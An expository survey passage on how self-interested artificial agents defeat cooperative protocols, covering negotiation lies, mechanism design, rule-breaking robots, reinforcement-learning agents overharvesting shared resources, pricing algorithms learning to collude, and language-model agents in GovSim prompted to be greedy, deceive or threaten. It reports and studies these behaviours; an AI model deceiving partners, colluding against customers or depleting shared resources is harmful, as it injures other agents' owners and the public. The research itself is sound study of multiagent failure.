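Even when every premise holds, a worst-case ratio is a poor guide to the typical loss. Roughgarden and Tardos report a result by Friedman that, for most levels of traffic in any network, the loss from selfish routing is much smaller than the worst case. However, *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) describes Braess's paradox as "neither rare nor anomalous" under realistic assumptions and lists New York, Boston and Seoul among the cities where researchers have observed it. Those cases involve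 human drivers, and when traffic speeds up after a road closes, the reason may be that some people have stopped making the trip. How often artificial agents cause such losses depends on what their owners or their training reward them for, so researchers have to run the agents or watch them in use to find out.

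## Theory: why rules made for cooperating agents fail

The drivers and herdsmen in these games follow no common procedure, but designers of multiagent systems usually give agents a protocol for reporting their tasks, dividing work and avoiding interference with each other. A protocol that works among benevolent agents can fail once an agent gains by breaking it.

### What cooperative protocols take on trust

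The Contract Net assumes that agents are willing to bid for tasks. Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, points out that it also assumes that bidders honestly report their abilities to the manager (the agent that announced the task) and that the winner does the job as well as it can.

A self-interested agent can do better by not bidding, which leaves it time for its own tasks, and when it does bid, it may gain by misstating its costs. Kraus describes Sandholm's version for transport firms, in which the price is halfway between the manager's announced maximum and the contractor's bid. Suppose the maximum is 10 and the delivery costs the contractor 4. An honest bid of 4 brings a price of 7 and a profit of 3, while a bid of 8 brings a price of 9 and a profit of 5. Exaggerating is more profitable unless a rival bids less. If a rival with a true cost of 6 bids honestly and wins,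 the delivery costs 2 more to carry out than necessary.

An agent can also lose by sharing information. An agent that finds an idle processor and tells the others will soon have to share it. If it keeps quiet, it has the processor to itself while the others wait for busy ones.

Kraus is mainly concerned with effort. Suppose a careful job is worth 10 to the manager and costs the contractor 3, while a careless one is worth 4 and costs 1. For a flat fee of 4, the contractor earns 1 by being careful and 3 by being careless. Being careless therefore earns it 2 more but lowers social welfare from 7 to 3. Kraus's remedy, which she adapts from economics, is a contract that ties the fee to something the manager can observe. If the manager can judge the result, a fee of 4 for good work and 1 for bad makes it better for the contractor to be careful. Such a contract is harder to design when luck also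 affects the result, because a careful contractor may then receive the lower fee.

### The postmen who lie

*Consenting Agents*, by Rosenschein and Zlotkin, gives the best-known analysis of lying between agents. Two postmen can save travel by exchanging letters before they set out. Letters weigh nothing, so only distance matters, and each postman must return to the post office. An agent's utility is the distance it saves compared with delivering its own letters alone. The two declare their letters and then choose the division with the highest product of their savings. If several divisions tie, they choose the one with the highest total savings, and a coin toss settles any remaining tie.

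In the first example, the post office is stop *a* on a ring road with eight stops, *a* to *h*, each a mile from the next. Agent 1 has letters for *b* and *f*, and agent 2 has one for *e*, halfway round. Working alone, each would walk 8 miles. If both tell the truth, they toss a coin and the loser walks the whole ring with all the letters, so each expects to walk 4 miles.

Now agent 1 hides its letter for *b*. It appears to need only the 6-mile trip to *f* and back, so nobody can expect it to agree to an 8-mile round. Agent 2 has to walk 8 miles in any case and loses nothing by taking the letter for *f*. Agent 1 hands over that letter, then secretly walks the 2 miles to *b* and back. Compared with what each could expect if agent 1 were honest, agent 1 walks 2 miles less and agent 2 walks 4 miles more. Together they walk 10 miles instead of 8.

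An agent can also claim to have a letter that doesn't exist. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes two agents who both have letters for the same two addresses, one 2 miles from the post office and the other 1 mile away on a separate road. If both are honest, each agent goes to one address, and a coin toss decides who gets the shorter trip. Each walks 3 miles on average, instead of the 6 it would walk alone.

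Agent 1 then claims to have another letter, for a house 3 miles beyond the nearer address. Agent 2 would not accept the 8-mile round trip to that house, so it goes to the farther address and walks 4 miles. Agent 1 walks 2 miles and never visits the house. Agent 2 cannot check whether the extra letter existed. Here the pair still walks 6 miles in total, so the lie only shifts a mile of work from agent 1 to agent 2.

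### Which lies pay

Both lies succeed because there are only a few ways to divide a small number of letters. Rosenschein and Zlotkin therefore let the agents agree on a lottery in which a weighted coin decides which agent delivers all the letters. The weights give both agents the same expected saving in distance, calculated from the letters they declare.

On the ring road, if agent 1 hides its letter for *b*, it now has a 3/8 chance of walking the full 8 miles. Otherwise it walks the 2-mile round trip to *b*. On average it walks 4.25 miles, slightly more than the 4 it would walk if it were honest. If agent 1 instead invents a letter, its claim to have more work gives it a 3/4 chance of delivering everything, so it expects to walk 4.5 miles instead of 3. In the remaining quarter of cases, it must hand over a letter that doesn't exist, and the designers can make the penalty for failing to do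 so as high as they need.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an invented letter a phantom if the agent cannot produce it, and a decoy if the agent can write one on demand. A decoy can defeat the lottery. In their example, agent 1's round is 6 miles alone, agent 2's is 4, and a joint round is 7. Honest agents save an average of 1.5 miles each. Agent 1 then writes a letter for an address on its own route that would lengthen the joint round to 9 miles. This reduces the apparent savings and changes the weights on the coin. Agent 1 now saves an average of 1.72 miles, about 0.2 more than before. Agent 2 saves only 0.5, a mile less than before, because it makes a useless detour whenever it loses the toss.

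Whether a lie can pay depends on how costs combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes of task, each contained in the one before:

- Tasks are subadditive if doing two sets together never costs more than doing them separately. Letters on any road network are an example, provided the postmen return to the office.
- They are concave if, in addition, an extra task never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Queries to a shared database meet this condition, as do letters on a road network without loops.
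- They are modular if the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. Faxes are modular, since the only expense is one connection per destination.

The table lists the lies that can benefit the agent who tells them. A general lottery may assign any two bundles of tasks by coin flip, while an all-or-nothing lottery gives all the tasks to one agent.

| Class of task | Fixed division | General lottery | All-or-nothing lottery |
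|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, decoy; phantom if unpunished | Decoy; phantom if unpunished |
| Concave | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden | None |
| Modular | Hidden | Hidden | None |

An entry means that the lie benefits the liar in at least one situation of that class, but not necessarily in all of them. The results cover two agents and assume that somebody can force both to carry out the deal.

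They also exclude side effects. One postman's trip never blocks the other's road, but many actions do get in others' way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives the example of a couple with one car and two workplaces, where either partner's best plan deprives the other of the car. The paper compares two rules for such settings when agents keep secret how much their goals are worth to them. The strict rule was more stable against manipulation but less efficient than the tolerant one.

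### Rules that make honesty pay

A rule is incentive-compatible if each agent does best by telling the truth. Examples are the all-or-nothing lottery for concave tasks and the simpler second-price auction.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine a telephone that collects bids from competing carriers whenever its owner makes a long-distance call. Suppose carrying the call costs one carrier 18 cents a minute and its only rival 20. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid, the first carrier has a reason to bid more than 18. If it guesses that its rival will bid 22, it may bid 21 and lose to a bid of 20, so the carrier with the higher cost handles the call.

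In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the other carrier's bid. If both bid their costs, 18 and 20 cents, the first carrier wins and receives 20. It would have received the same amount by bidding 19, but a bid of 21 would have lost it the call and its 2-cent profit. A bid of 1 cent would also have brought it 20, but if the rival had bid 10, the first carrier would have had to carry an 18-cent call for 10. Whatever the rival bids, a carrier can't do better than bidding its true cost, so neither needs to predict the other's bid.

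The customer pays 20 cents for a call that costs 18. The rule also protects only against a carrier that acts alone. If the two carriers agree that the second will bid 50 cents, the first receives 50 cents and can share the profit.

### What no rule can achieve

Several theorems show that some goals cannot be achieved with any incentive-compatible rule. The theorems apply even to elaborate procedures because of the revelation principle. As Zlotkin and Rosenschein summarise it, whatever a designer can achieve with an indirect procedure, the designer can also achieve by asking agents for their preferences under a rule that gives them reason to answer truthfully.

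The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to rules that choose an option based on agents' reported rankings, without payments. Suppose at least three options can win, agents may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance. Then, unless the same agent's ranking always decides the outcome, some agent can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

For example, five agents vote on whether to schedule maintenance at 1, 2 or 4 a.m., and ties go to the earlier hour. Two want 1, two want 2 and one wants 4, and each prefers hours closer to its favourite. If everyone votes honestly, 1 and 2 tie, so 1 wins. The fifth agent does better by voting for 2. But the theorem applies only when agents may hold any ranking, and these agents all rank hours by distance from their favourite. Picking the median of the five stated favourites selects 2 a.m. and gives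 no agent a reason to lie. The theorem doesn't apply to the second-price auction for a similar reason, since every carrier prefers more money to less.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, even with payments, no rule can bring about every worthwhile trade between one seller and one buyer if both are free to refuse and no outsider contributes money. Their theorem assumes that each party knows only their own valuation of the item, that the two valuations are independent, and that their possible ranges overlap, so that a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

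Suppose an hour of processor time is worth 4 to the seller and 7 to the buyer. Neither has a reason to lie about that value if the buyer pays the seller's stated value and the seller receives the buyer's. But the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 7, so an outsider has to add 3. If they trade at the midpoint of their stated values instead, the seller has a reason to overstate and the buyer has a reason to understate. A seller who values the hour at 6 may ask for 8, and then a buyer who would have paid 7 doesn't buy it.

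Holmström (1982) studied teams whose members see only their total output. Suppose each of four agents can spend 1 unit of effort to add 2 units of output. If all four work, output is 8, and if one shirks, it is 6. Shirking saves an agent 1 unit of effort, so to deter it, each agent's share must be at least 1 lower when output is 6 than when it is 8. The four shares must then fall by at least 4 in total, but output falls by only 2. So no rule that divides the whole output among the agents makes full effort a Nash equilibrium, even if the shares are unequal. Holmström proved this for teams in general when effort can vary continuously.

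An outsider can solve the problem by paying each agent 2 units if output reaches 8, and otherwise paying nothing and keeping the output. Full effort is then an equilibrium, but the outsider profits if the team fails, so it could gain by bribing one agent to shirk. The team could also avoid the problem if it could observe each agent's contribution.

Truthful voting rules can have the same difficulty. Zlotkin and Rosenschein discuss the Clarke tax, which makes honest voting each agent's best strategy by charging agents for the effect of their votes. The money has to leave the system, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein count it as waste.

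### When the setting changes

A common objection to designed rules is that they suit fixed settings better than changing ones. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's results lend this some support. They stress that a rule's properties depend closely on the setting and that small changes can remove them. Suppose two addresses lie a mile from the post office in opposite directions. If the postmen need not return to the post office, each delivery alone takes a 1-mile walk, but one agent making both must walk 3 miles. The tasks are no longer subadditive, so none of the guarantees in the table applies. Similarly, a new road that closes a loop can make decoys profitable under a lottery that was previously safe.

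Zlotkin and Rosenschein acknowledge that where the structure of the setting keeps changing, it may work better to have communities of programs develop and revise their own conventions as they interact, as in work they cite by Gasser. But a stable rule has an advantage in an open system, where the members change while the tasks stay similar. If each member does best by following the rule, newcomers have no reason to break it, and the designer doesn't have to know who they are.

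### Why fault tolerance does not cover the case

Engineers already build systems that keep working when some members misbehave. The most demanding form, Byzantine fault tolerance, assumes a faulty member may do anything, including sending different messages to different partners. Standard protocols require fewer than a third of the members to be faulty, so a system of 10 can tolerate 3.

That limit is reasonable for crashes and break-ins that affect a few machines at a time, but self-interest can affect every member at once. In a group of ten, if skipping a step saves one member bandwidth, it saves the others bandwidth too, and all ten may skip it. Game theory on its own has the opposite weakness, because an equilibrium in which every member acts rationally can collapse if a few machines carry malware and act against their owners' interests.

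Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues combined the two approaches in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), for services run by many independent parties. Their model has three kinds of member. Byzantine members may deviate from the protocol in any way because they are broken, misconfigured or malicious. Altruistic members follow the protocol even when it doesn't benefit them. Rational members deviate whenever this benefits them. A designer using this model has to make the protocol worth following for rational members and ensure that it keeps working whatever the Byzantine members do.

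On this basis, Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service in which users store copies of one another's files. Each user has a reason to delete other people's files to free disk space while still relying on others to keep theirs. If everyone does this, no backups remain. Under a rule that drops the backups of anyone caught without the files they promised to keep, a user can lose more than they gain by deleting files. According to Aiyer and colleagues, no earlier backup service of this kind could withstand Byzantine users while also placing no limit on how many users were rational.

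The service can tolerate any number of rational members only if the designer has modelled their interests correctly. A user who accepts a bribe to delete a rival's files is acting rationally, but if the model leaves out bribes, that user behaves like a Byzantine member, and the service can withstand only a limited number of Byzantine members.

### Social laws and rule-breakers

Some designers avoid negotiation by giving every agent the same conventions in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz called such conventions social laws in 1994. In one of their examples, robots on a grid travel up some main columns and down others, and left or right on alternate main rows. They cross intersections in order of arrival and follow a set path in and out of the smaller blocks. If every robot obeys, no robots collide and each can reach any point within a known time.

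Zlotkin and Rosenschein objected that a robot might do better by breaking such laws while everyone else obeyed them. Southey, in *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*, tested this in a simulation with eight law-abiding robots and one rule-breaker on a grid of 48 by 48 points. Whenever a robot reached its destination, it received a new random one, and each run lasted 10 million steps. Southey counted collisions, but they did not slow the robots down.

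| Ninth robot | Destinations it reached | Average for law-abiding robots | Their average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63,402 | 0 |
| Takes the shortest path but avoids others | 313,870 | 63,377 | 0 |
| Takes the shortest path regardless | 318,122 | 63,300 | 2,004 |
| Obeys, but stops at random half the time | 32,217 | 60,712 | 0 |
| Blocks an intersection | – | 1 | 0 |

The careful rule-breaker reached almost five times as many destinations as the others. It looked two squares ahead, worked out where the laws would allow nearby robots to move, and kept clear of those squares. The reckless one reached only 1.4% more destinations than the careful one and had about 16,000 collisions. If each collision cancelled out more than about a quarter of the value of reaching a destination, being careful would have been the better strategy. The malicious robot, which blocked an intersection,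 had trapped all the others within 300 steps.

The careful robot did not reduce social welfare in this test. The others lost almost nothing, and the total number of destinations rose. But every robot has the same incentive to break the laws, and the careful strategy works only because law-abiding robots are predictable. Southey points out that the strategy has trouble when other rule-breakers are present. He tested only one rule-breaker at a time, so the results do not show how much the group would lose if all nine robots switched.

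He also considered letting a robot drop its least important law when it gets stuck. This could free robots from a blocked intersection, but dropping the law would also remove most of the guarantees. A central authority could instead punish violators, for example by having law-abiding robots block them, but an open system may not have such an authority.

### Finding the profitable deviation

The theory shows that an agent can gain by lying, shirking or breaking a rule under certain protocols, but it assumes that the agent can find the opportunity. Zlotkin and Rosenschein argue that programs resemble the ideal players of game theory more closely than people do, because programs have consistent goals and fixed strategies, but they concede that programs have limited reasoning power.

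An agent that cannot guess where its partner is going may do better to tell the truth, because whether a lie helps can depend on the partner's letters. On the ring road, hiding the letter for *b* helps agent 1 because agent 2's letter is for *e*. Suppose agent 2's letter were for *g*, 2 miles from the post office on the same side as *f*. If agent 1 is honest, it takes the letters for *f* and *g* and walks 6 miles, while agent 2 walks 2 miles to *b* and back. If agent 1 hides its letter for *b*, it still delivers to *f* and *g* and then has to walk to *b*, for a total of 8 miles.

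An agent can tell other lies with very little knowledge. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that, in an all-or-nothing lottery over subadditive tasks, an agent that knows only that its own tasks take more work than its partner's can construct a decoy that may help it and never hurts it. Southey's careful robot needed only to know the traffic laws and see two squares in each direction. A designer can write such a strategy into an agent; otherwise the agent has to discover it by reasoning or trial and error.

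## Simulations: agents that learn to take more than their share

Southey wrote his rule-breaking robot's strategy himself. In other simulations, researchers give agents only a reward and let them find a strategy through reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and gradually favours those that have led to the most reward. It discounts rewards more the longer they take to arrive. Its first choices are random, and it keeps making some random choices during training to find out how much reward other actions bring.

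### Why learning tends towards overuse

Suppose twelve agents pick apples in an orchard where apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby. An agent that picks an apple gets a reward of 1 at once, but the orchard yields three fewer apples 100 steps later. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, that loss is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.1, at the time of picking. An agent alone in the orchard bears the whole loss, so it does better to leave the apple. If twelve agents share the loss equally, each bears only about 0.09, so the agent does better to pick it.

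The agents do not know these numbers and have to learn them from experience. They learn about the gain quickly because it comes straight after the action. The loss comes much later and is hard to separate from the effects of what the other eleven did. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines an intertemporal social dilemma as a situation in which defection pays best in the short term but leaves the group worse off in the long term. It notes that both animals and learning algorithms often fail to connect an action with its distant consequences. In the orchard, however, even an agent that connected the loss perfectly with its action would still pick the apple, because its loss of 0.09 is less than its gain of 1.

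### Gathering and Wolfpack

In most earlier models of social dilemmas, an agent simply chose to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies games in which agents have to learn how to do either. In these games, called sequential social dilemmas, cooperation and defection are strategies that take many steps to carry out, and their total payoffs have the structure of a social dilemma.

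In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 and reappears after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Firing brings no reward in itself, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself for a while.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and measured how often they fired. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. An agent gained nothing by removing its rival if apples reappeared faster than it could collect them.

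To check whether this was a social dilemma, the researchers matched agents trained in peaceful conditions against agents trained in aggressive ones and recorded their payoffs. When the payoffs formed a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had no such time.

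In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The agents hunted together more often when this distance or the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some found each other first, then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. As in Gathering, each agent learned only from its own rewards, but in Wolfpack cooperating gave each agent a larger reward at the moment of capture.

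### Emptying the orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger experiment, with twelve agents in an orchard like the one above. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples were nearby, a 1% chance if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none. A bare patch therefore stayed bare until the game reset after 1,000 steps. An agent could again remove others with a beam, this time for 25 steps.

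An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. With twelve, the outcome went through three phases:

- For about the first 900 games, the agents learned to head for the densest patches and stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. The orchard stayed full.
- They then became so good at picking that apples had no time to grow back. By about the 1,500th game, they were collecting less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random, and the orchard was bare about halfway through each game.
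- As apples became scarce, the agents found that removing a rival left more for themselves. With fewer agents picking at any time, the orchard recovered, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

In the second phase, each agent had become more skilled at its own task, yet the group's harvest fell by more than half. The local improvement assumption failed here even though nobody had programmed the agents to overharvest. Perolat and colleagues note that an observer who tracked only individual rewards would have missed what was happening to the group.

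In the third phase, the agents' attacks on one another protected the shared resource. In a version of the game without the beam, agents often emptied the orchard before the end. But self-interest then led the agents to fight too much. After 3,000 games, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all of them to use it. The average harvest, however, was highest when seven agents did not use it.

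Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to drive others out of a small territory, where it kept the apples growing and earned more than they did. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map of apples. When all twelve had the beam, walls made territories easier to defend, and the harvest became more unequal.

Hughes and colleagues added a game in which agents have to provide a shared good rather than avoid overusing one. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples that grow only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up in the water, and the game starts with slightly too much for apples to grow. Cleaning brings no reward, so each agent does better to stay among the apples while others clean. Ordinary learning agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either Cleanup or Harvest, a five-agent version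 of the orchard.

Hughes and colleagues got better results by changing the agents' rewards. In Cleanup, a penalty for earning more than others made agents contribute more to cleaning. In Harvest, a penalty for earning less than others worked better, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent learned to fine agents that took too much. Both penalties take effect soon after one agent starts earning more than the others, long before the orchard runs out. The agents could therefore do better in these games, but their original rewards had not led them to learn how.

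### Learning to keep prices high

Learning agents can also harm others by cooperating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the agents were pricing programs for competing firms, and their cooperation harmed the firms' customers.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. In the basic version, two firms each chose one of 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. That gives 225 situations and 15 actions in each, or 3,375 entries. After each choice, the program updated one entry:

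new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best value in the next situation)

Here *α* is the learning rate and *δ* the discount factor. The programs chose prices at random at first, but did so less often over time. They could not communicate, were not instructed to collude and had no prior information about the market.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is the profit the firms would earn as a single monopoly. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of random exploration, the programs reached 70% to 90%. The table shows how the average varied across markets for one choice of these settings.

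| Market | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two firms, large random changes in demand | 70% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Two short-sighted firms (*δ* = 0.35) | 16% |

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning firms restricted output even more when they had no memory and so could not punish one another. In Calvano and colleagues' own experiment, programs without memory priced almost competitively, as did short-sighted ones. Up to 12 percentage points of the 16% in the last row could come from rounding to the available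 prices.

In a direct test for punishment, one program was forced to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the punishment made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had thus learned to punish a price cut and then resume cooperating, much like players in the theory of repeated games.

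That theory also suggests why these agents cooperated when those in the orchard did not. A firm sees its rival's price cut in the next period, can respond at once, and has only one to three rivals to watch. An agent in the orchard cannot easily tell who took too much, and the damage appears later. The collusion helps the firms but makes customers pay more. It also lowers social welfare, because some people don't buy a product that is worth more to them than it costs to supply.

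### Objections to the pricing result

The programs learned very slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle with medium settings. That would be more than a year and a half if prices changed every minute, and about eight years if they changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that profits began to rise long before the programs settled. They also suggest that firms could train their programs in a simulated market before using them.

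When trained programs were paired with new partners, their profits fell from 85% to about 20% on the same scale, which means that most of what they had learned worked only with their original partner. They then adapted to the new partner in less than a tenth of the time their original training took, though their profits ended somewhat lower than before.

*Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, examines how Q-learning works. In an early version, they saw "no immediate reason for alarm". In the version published in *Management Science*, they argue that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's goals. They also object that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm, whereas a real firm could switch to a different program if its current one performed badly for months.

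Other simulations changed the market. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, firms set prices in turn instead of simultaneously. The programs learned to collude when they had few prices to choose from. As the number of prices grew, they more often ended in cycles in which the two firms behaved differently, but prices stayed above the competitive level. Ballestero (2021), in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, added random cost changes to Klein's model and still found profits above the competitive level.

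These results make it less likely that the high prices were an accident of one market model. But the competing firms in both studies used Q-learning, so the objection that real rivals may use different programs remains. A simulation also cannot show whether the pricing software that firms actually use behaves this way.

### When some self-interest helps

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found that rewarding every agent for the group's total was not the best choice in Cleanup, though it is an obvious solution if learning from private rewards causes these losses. They put six agents in three teams of two and gave each agent a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's average and the average of all six. They called these weights the agent's credo.

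Agents with purely private rewards did worst. Agents that learned only from the average reward of all six also fell well short of the best result. In a typical run, four of them cleaned and only two picked apples, and the mean reward was 230.3. When each agent's own reward was weighted 0.2 and the group average 0.8, two agents cleaned and four picked, and the mean rose by 33% to 305.5.

The weights change what an agent can learn from picking an apple. Under a fully shared reward, each apple gives every agent one sixth of a point, whoever picks it. A cleaner gets a steady reward from the two pickers' apples, with little evidence that picking would add more. With a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, an agent gets 0.2 + 0.8/6, or about 0.33 points, for an apple it picks itself and 0.13 for one another agent picks, which makes its own contribution easier to detect. Radke and colleagues likewise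 suspect that agents have more trouble judging the effects of their own actions when more of them share a reward.

Grouping agents into teams also helped. When agents weighted their own reward at 0.2 and their team's at 0.8, they reached a mean of 299.4, because two of the teams each divided the work between a cleaner and a picker. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, only one team learned to do this fully, and the mean fell to 249.8.

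The fully sharing agents would also have earned a higher reward from the better division of labour, but they did not find it. The experiment therefore shows that a little private reward can help agents learn what serves the shared goal, not that selfish goals are better for a group. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents, where there was no work to divide, Radke and colleagues found that agents with a fully shared reward learned to cooperate with everyone, the best possible outcome in that game.

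A similar-sounding result from control engineering concerns trust. *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?* (Ballotta, Como and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that try to agree on the average of their observations while some of them broadcast misleading values. At each step, a normal agent combines its original observation, with weight *λ*, and its neighbours' latest values, with weight 1 − *λ*. Ballotta and colleagues call *λ* "competition".

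Suppose three sensors read 10, 20 and 30, so the right answer is 20, and a fourth always broadcasts 30. Each normal sensor gives equal weight to the other three. If the normal sensors rely only on the others (*λ* = 0), the fourth eventually pulls them all to 30, and their squared errors add up to 300. If they ignore the others (*λ* = 1), they keep their original readings, and the total is 200. With *λ* = 0.5, they settle at about 18, 22.5 and 27, and the total is about 55.

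Ballotta and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in general, with partial trust usually working better than either extreme. But a sensor with a high *λ* is cautious rather than selfish, since it is still designed to compute the correct average. The misbehaving agents aren't self-interested learners either, because they send biased, noisy values regardless of what happens. The study supports caution towards unreliable partners, but it gives little evidence on whether self-interest benefits a group.

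### How far the results extend

A simulation can prove that a certain reward and training method are enough to produce harm in the simulated environment, but it cannot show how often such conditions occur elsewhere. Modest changes to the agents can also alter the outcome.

Leibo and colleagues varied the size of the neural network that made each agent's decisions. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so in each game the larger network was better at learning the more difficult behaviour. The results therefore give no simple rule for whether more capable agents will do more harm. The standard networks were also tiny, with two layers of 32 units.

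In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that valued future rewards more were more likely to defect. Leibo and colleagues explain the result in Gathering by the delay between attack and reward, since an agent must spend time aiming at its rival before it can collect the extra apples. Calvano's pricing programs instead fit the theory of repeated games, in which agents that value the future more can sustain cooperation more easily.

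These simulations also leave out much of what people do when they share a resource. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents could not bargain, try to build consensus or take a dispute to a local official.

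## Experiments with language models sharing a resource

Unlike the learning agents in the orchard, which could attack one another but not talk, language-model agents can discuss how much each should take. They can also learn the consequences of overuse from their prompt instead of by repeatedly ruining the resource. Researchers have tested whether these advantages are enough for the agents to sustain a shared resource.

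### GovSim

Many of these tests build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one of its three scenarios, agents fish in the same lake. Each month they talk, then each decides how much to catch. The other two involve sheep and pollution. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each group as five copies of the same model. Each agent tries to maximise its own consumption, but the group needs the resource to last.

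Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes, only 40 remain, and these grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20 tonnes, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tonnes and empty the lake.

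GovSim's main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts until the end. Piatti and colleagues found that all but the most powerful models failed to reach a sustainable equilibrium, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to success.

When a fishery in GovSim collapses, the agents may have been selfish, or they may not have foreseen the effect of their catches. One version of the prompt therefore tells each agent how much everyone can take before the stock starts to shrink. If a group overfishes without this information but not with it, poor forecasting caused at least part of the overfishing.

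Some later models do much better. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) ran GovSim with groups of four for up to 12 rounds. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini kept the resource going to the end in every run, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 80% of runs. The other three models did so in 33% of runs or fewer. The groups were smaller than in the original study, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

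### One uncooperative agent in a stable group

Kulshreshtha and colleagues then made one of the four agents uncooperative in one of six ways: being greedy, deceiving the others, threatening them, punishing them, grabbing resources first or starting panic buying. Another model wrote five plans for this agent, each with a message and a catch for every round, and the researchers' software chose the highest-scoring plan that followed the rules. The plan was revised after each round to suit what the others had done. The table gives averages over the six behaviours.

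| Model | Survival rate, no uncooperative agent | Survival rate, one uncooperative agent | Rounds survived, none | Rounds survived, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 10 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1.0 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the average amount each agent collected fell from 120 units to 47.7, so the group's total fell from 480 to about 191.

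The lake example above shows how one agent can do so much damage. Suppose three agents take 10 tonnes a month and a fourth takes 25, for a total of 55, only 5 more than the lake can replace. The stock falls to 90 in the second month, 70 in the third and 30 in the fourth, when the agents take all that is left. If the greedy agent always gets its 25 tonnes, it ends with 100. It would have collected 120 in a year by taking 10 a month, so it loses 20 tonnes by being greedy, and each of the others loses far more.

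The fastest collapses in the experiment came from greed and from grabbing first. Groups with a punishing agent lasted longest, because that agent took more only after another had exceeded a limit. Its retaliation could still be ruinous. One sample plan uses the permanent retaliation described in repeated-game theory. The agent takes at most 8 units a round until another agent takes 15, and then takes 40 in every remaining round.

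The researchers instructed the greedy agent to deplete the area "as quickly as possible for personal benefit", which goes beyond maximising its own catch over 12 rounds. The harm also depended on the planning software. A combined score for the group's stability fell to 51% of its normal level with a single unchecked plan and to 16% with the full procedure. The results show that a group that manages well on its own can be fragile, but not how often an agent would behave like this without such instructions.

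### How selfish instructions spread

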